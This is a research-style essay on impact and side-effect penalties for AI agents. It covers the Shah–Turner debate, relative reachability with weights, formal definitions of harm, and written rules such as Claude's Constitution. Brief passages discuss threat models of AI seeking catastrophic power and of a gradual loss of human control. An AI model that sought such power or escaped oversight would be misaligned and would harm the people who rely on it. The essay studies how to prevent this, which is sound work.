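A side-effect penalty needs less information about what people value than a duty to rescue does, but Rohin Shah doubted that it could work without any.

### Shah's three requirements

Shah believed, but did not claim to have proved, that no penalty can be neutral, rule out every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. He later said the combination was hard to achieve, and he expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two requirements.

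Any two of the requirements are easy to combine. A penalty of zero is neutral and leaves the agent useful. A goal that fully matched human values would be useful and safe. Shah's example of a neutral and safe penalty gives every policy except doing nothing a penalty of 2. If the task reward is at most 1 and doing nothing earns 0, acting earns −1 at best, so the agent never acts, whether to open the sluice in world B or to close it in world A.

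Shah pointed out that this penalty met nearly all the requirements on Turner's list. Turner answered that it failed the requirement that an impact measure correspond to a natural concept. Shah found it more natural to penalize every departure from inaction than to penalize gains and losses alike. Either way, the example shows that a list of requirements has to include usefulness.

Turner issued two challenges in reply. One was that nobody had named a goal that his penalty blocked altogether, only methods. Shah suggested the goal of designing a robot to care for elderly people. He suspected that an agent either could not do this with low impact or could do it in a way that led to catastrophe, perhaps because the design helped people build dangerous AI.

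Turner also asked for an example of an existential catastrophe that would have a low impact on a neutral measure. Another participant described a gradual one, in which AI systems speed up change until people can no longer understand their situation or steer it. The participant also wanted AI to help people negotiate agreements and improve their institutions, and asked in what sense the catastrophe would have a larger objective impact than this help. Turner replied that limiting each agent's impact would at least slow the process down. That seems right, but the same limit applies whether an agent strengthens an institution or weakens it.

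In matched worlds, a value-neutral penalty large enough to rule out the flood, whatever the reward, also rules out eradicating the disease. The relabeled dam example therefore proves a small part of what Shah believes, but not the rest, because human extinction may have no harmless counterpart that changes the world in the same way.

### Stopping only the pursuit of power

Turner later narrowed what he wanted from a penalty. In the comments on Krakovna's post about baselines, he separated two jobs: stopping a very capable agent from seeking catastrophic amounts of power, and discouraging ordinary side effects, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thought that a clean solution to the first, if one exists, needs no information about what things in the world mean, but he expected a full solution to the second to need some.

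His two reasons were that people value cats and pigeons differently and that some effects are too far from the agent to change what it can achieve. If the agent's action breaks a vase on the other side of the planet, its attainable utility will not change.

The narrower aim is easier to keep neutral, but it covers little of the dam example. In world B, the agent may gain no power by opening the sluice and flooding the valley. In the two-state model, a neutral penalty that deters resistance to shutdown also deters the rescue in world A.

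Koen Holtman, another researcher in the discussion, thought even the narrower aim needed a richer model. In his view, power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with different goals share an environment, so anyone studying it needs a model with at least two players. Turner thought it should be enough to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself. A program that followed Holtman's suggestion would need information about which parts of the world are players, which is information about meaning but not yet about what anybody wants.

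### The bucket by the pool

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna used an example from Armstrong to support her agreement with Shah, though she was not sure how much she liked it. In the example, an agent may take a path that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People probably don't care if the water is ordinary, but they may care a great deal if it is some special kind.

A neutral measure could detect a chemical difference in the water, though it could not tell whether the difference mattered. But if the water is special because a priest has blessed it for a baptism, no measurement of the water would reveal the difference.

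Krakovna did not think designers needed to insist on neutrality. They could include preferences in how the measure represents the world, in the weights it gives to different options, or in both. She raised the objection that if designers must learn people's preferences anyway, a penalty may be no easier to build than a complete account of human values. She tentatively replied that a separate term for low impact would make the reward easier for people to interpret.

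Keeping the penalty as a separate term can make mistakes easier to find. An engineer reading a list of weights might notice a zero beside "people in the valley are alive", but would have more trouble finding the same mistake inside one large learned reward. However, a separate term is not an independent backup if its weights come from the same learning process as the rest of the reward.

### From a choice of variables to a list of harms

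The neutral one-sided penalty gave the right answers for the flood and the wrong ones for the disease. The table lists the undiscounted penalties after a designer adds three kinds of information.

| Information added | Opens the sluice in world B | Closes the sluice in world A | Eradicates the disease | Sabotages the eradication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Variables: only whether people are alive | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, if the disease kills |
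| Weights: all on the dry valley and the extinct disease | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List of harms: drowning and illness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the model's only variables record whether people are alive, the virus is not part of the model, and the agent incurs no penalty for making it extinct. If the disease would have killed someone, sabotage is penalized because it removes a life that the baseline contains. The designer never has to tell the program that death is bad, because death is irreversible and the model contains nothing else to lose. This gives the right answer in all four cases with very little information. But the agent can now destroy anything outside the model without penalty, including the vase and the healthy files. And if the disease causes pain but no deaths, sabotage again carries no penalty.

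**Weights on states.** A designer can instead keep every state and give some of them more weight:

$$d_w(s; s') = \sum_y w(y)\, \max\left( C(s'; y) - C(s; y),\ 0 \right)$$

The weights add up to 1, and equal weights give ordinary relative reachability. Putting all the weight on the dry valley doubles the penalty for the flood, and putting it all on the extinct disease removes the penalty for eradication. Sabotage still incurs no penalty, because the agent could eradicate the disease later, even if it never does. Discounting adds a penalty for the delay. If restarting the campaign would take 100 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the penalty for sabotage is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 0.63.

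Krakovna suggested that weights could favor states in which pigeons or cats are alive. Holtman asked how such a measure would choose between driving over one person, some number of pigeons and some number of cats. Weights can express an answer, but someone has to decide how much a person, a pigeon and a cat each count relative to the others. A designer also couldn't weight every state of the real world individually, and would have to weight whole categories, such as states in which more people are alive.

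Hand-picked auxiliary goals can reward degrees of success, such as the number of people alive in the valley. Using such goals with an absolute penalty can backfire, because the agent is still penalized as much for saving the valley as for flooding it. The more closely the goals match what people want, the more directly an absolute penalty discourages the agent from providing it. A one-sided penalty avoids this and treats the disease much as the weights do. Eradicating the disease incurs no penalty, and the penalty for sabotage depends on how long the agent would need to repair the damage.

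The designer must also decide how to divide the goals. Suppose ten people will die unless the agent acts, and it saves them by killing an eleventh. If the only goal is the number of these people left alive, that number rises from one to ten and the penalty is zero. If each person's survival is a separate goal, the agent is penalized for the person it killed. Anyone who thinks that rights against harm outweigh rights to help will want separate goals. But with separate goals, the agent is again penalized for eradicating the virus if the virus's survival is one of them.

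**Preferences inferred from the world.** Krakovna suggested that the weights could also come from observation, and cited RLSP, a method in which an agent learns preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. In the dam example, people built a dam, fitted a sluice and put houses below it, which is good evidence that they don't want the valley under water. Preferences about the disease are harder to infer. Clinics and vaccine stores suggest that people want to be rid of it, but it may have circulated for centuries, and an agent could mistake people's failure to eliminate it for acceptance.

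Holtman doubted that such methods use as little human input as they seem to. A designer might define bad impact as whatever makes the owner press a "do not like" button. The code is short, but the signal depends on everything the owner knows and cares about. He thought a penalty for departing from the existing world also carries a great deal of information when that world is the real one. A designer can therefore write down much less value information than the penalty uses. Penalties that rely on inferred preferences still fail the strict test of neutrality.

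**A list of harms.** The last option is to list harms, such as drowning and illness, and penalize the agent for each one it causes. The saboteur then receives the full penalty, because the penalty depends on what happens to people rather than on what the agent could still do about it. Any harm missing from the list would go unpenalized. The designer could apply the neutral measure to everything outside the list, but this would again penalize the loss of the virus. To prevent that, someone would have to write a second list, of changes the agent may make.

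### Harm compared with a default

A list of harms does not determine how bad each harm is or what to compare it with. Formal definitions of harm measure severity with an assumed utility function for the person affected, and they use a default as the point of comparison. Two groups disagree about what kind of default it should be.

Richens and colleagues use a default action $\bar a$. If $U_a$ is the person's utility after the actual action and $U_{\bar a}$ what it would have been after the default, the agent maximizes

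$$U_a - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(U_{\bar a} - U_a,\ 0\right)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the agent's aversion to causing harm. This has the form of a one-sided penalty, with a person's utility in place of reachability. With doing nothing as the default, opening the sluice in world B counts as harm and standing idle in world A does not. On the same reasoning, a passer-by with no duty of care who leaves a patient untreated does no harm, though Richens and colleagues add that the failure may still be morally reprehensible.

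Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default level of utility $d$ instead. If an action, rather than some alternative, causes outcome $o$ rather than $o'$, the harm relative to that alternative is

$$\max\left(\min(d,\ u(o')) - u(o),\ 0\right)$$

and the harm of the action is the largest such value over all the alternatives. If the flood has a utility of 0 and the dry valley a utility of 1, opening the sluice in world B has a harm of $d$. Standing idle in world A also has a harm of $d$, because the agent could have closed the sluice. The definition separates the two only if $d$ is higher in world B, for example because the people there can expect to stay dry and the people in world A cannot. It allows $d$ to vary with the context, but someone must decide what people can expect.

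The two approaches also give different harm figures for a choice between medicines. Half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent survive, yet doctors prefer the first. For Richens and colleagues, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms the 10 percent of patients it kills who would have recovered untreated. For Beckers and colleagues, Treatment 1 harms 16 percent and Treatment 2 harms 20 percent. The 16 percent are patients who die after Treatment 1 but would have survived Treatment 2, so this method counts some failures to give better help as harm.

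Each group has examples that the other finds hard to explain. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes a doctor who prescribes a standard medicine to a patient with a very rare allergy. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor has done no harm, however badly the patient reacts. Richens and colleagues answer that the right comparison is with no treatment, since the question is what the medicine did.

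In their own counterexample, a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to save him, and another will shoot if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had tried to save him. Because the first sharpshooter did not actually shoot, the rival definition lets an analyst assume that he would not have shot during a rescue either. The rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. The same kind of assumption correctly identifies Franz as the killer when Hans was ready to take his place, so the definition's defenders cannot simply drop it.

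A penalty based on the second definition can fail to favor a rescue that hurts someone. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. The paper gives Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision. With a default of 1, the formula gives a harm of 0.5 both for steering into the fence and for doing nothing. A stricter version of the definition excludes cases in which the alternative would have been worse, so only doing nothing counts as harmful. Bob can still object that the car should have alerted him because he could have avoided the injury by driving himself. If he is right and the model includes that option, steering into the fence becomes strictly harmful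 too.

Both groups let the user choose the default, which may require knowing the local custom. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

Adding up harms to different people requires further judgments. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The total harm is the same, but Beckers and colleagues observe that people would feel very differently about the two policies if one's victims all came from a single poor minority and the other's were effectively random.

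Even an agent that knows what people value needs a baseline. Richens and colleagues proved that, if a person's utility depends enough on outcomes, any objective that scores only actions and outcomes becomes needlessly harmful after some change in the environment. Such an objective cannot separate losses the agent causes from losses that would have happened anyway. In one of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment. An assistant that penalizes risk may cancel the investment to protect her from ordinary market swings, much as the agent with the starting-state baseline took the sushi. An assistant that penalizes harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces her expected return.

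Later work still assumes that somebody supplies the utility. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls the definition with a default utility an appealing starting point, and suggests including a limit on harm in a safety specification and checking it against a model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a baseline decision that led to a harmless outcome. Its utility has only two values and might track, for example, sensitive features of the environment.

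*Owner-Harm* (2026) defines when an agent harms its owner, the person or company that deploys it. The owner's utility must be lower at the end than at the start, and one of the agent's actions must have caused the drop. The causal condition ensures that the agent isn't blamed for declines it didn't cause, but the comparison with the start misses harms that block an improvement. If the owner's staff are ill at the start and the agent sabotages the cure, their condition is no worse than before, so the sabotage doesn't count as harm. The definition also excludes harm to everyone else, so an agent that floods a valley where its owner has no interests does no owner-harm.

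### Rules for deployed models

Companies that build language models have put some values into writing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic generally prefers broad principles and good judgment to fixed rules, which people can apply badly in situations nobody anticipated. The exceptions are hard constraints, which are rules against some high-stakes behaviors that Claude should never engage in. One of them, Fortune (2026) reports, is never to provide meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks.

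As worded, this rule limits what Claude itself does and does not require it to look for attacks or stop them. A model that spends the day correcting spreadsheets complies, even if it could have prevented an attack that took place. In terms of the two scaling factors, the rule makes $\beta_D$ infinite for a listed harm and leaves $\beta_A$ at zero.

A rule never to give meaningful assistance to any outcome on a list $L$ is neutral in form, because it restricts the agent's own conduct whatever $L$ contains. Someone opposed to medicine could list the eradication of diseases without changing the rest of the rule. Choosing to list bioweapons attacks instead requires a value judgment. Interpreting "assistance" may require another, because someone has to decide whether a model that switches off a laboratory's alarm has assisted the thief who then steals a virus.

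The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* introduces its red-line principles by calling human safety and human rights paramount to the company's mission. In one of the commitments, OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages, which are standing instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. This again limits OpenAI's own conduct and does not commit it to preventing other developers from doing the same. The objectivity that this commitment protects is a value, as human rights are.

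OpenAI is reluctant to build in much more than this. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A short list of prohibitions requires fewer moral judgments, because the company decides only what belongs on the list and can leave most other questions to the user.

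A written rule of this kind is a weaker backup than a penalty that a programmer computes separately. According to Fortune, Claude uses the constitution during training to critique and revise its own responses. The model therefore learns the hard constraints the same way it learns its other values. People can at least read and dispute the rules easily, which is the advantage Krakovna hoped a separate penalty would have.

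If a developer added a rule against drowning people to such a list, the model could not open the sluice in world B. The rule would let it close the sluice in world A but give it no reason to, so the reason would have to come from elsewhere in its training. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the world as well as be helpful, and a model that had learned to care would close the sluice without being required to.
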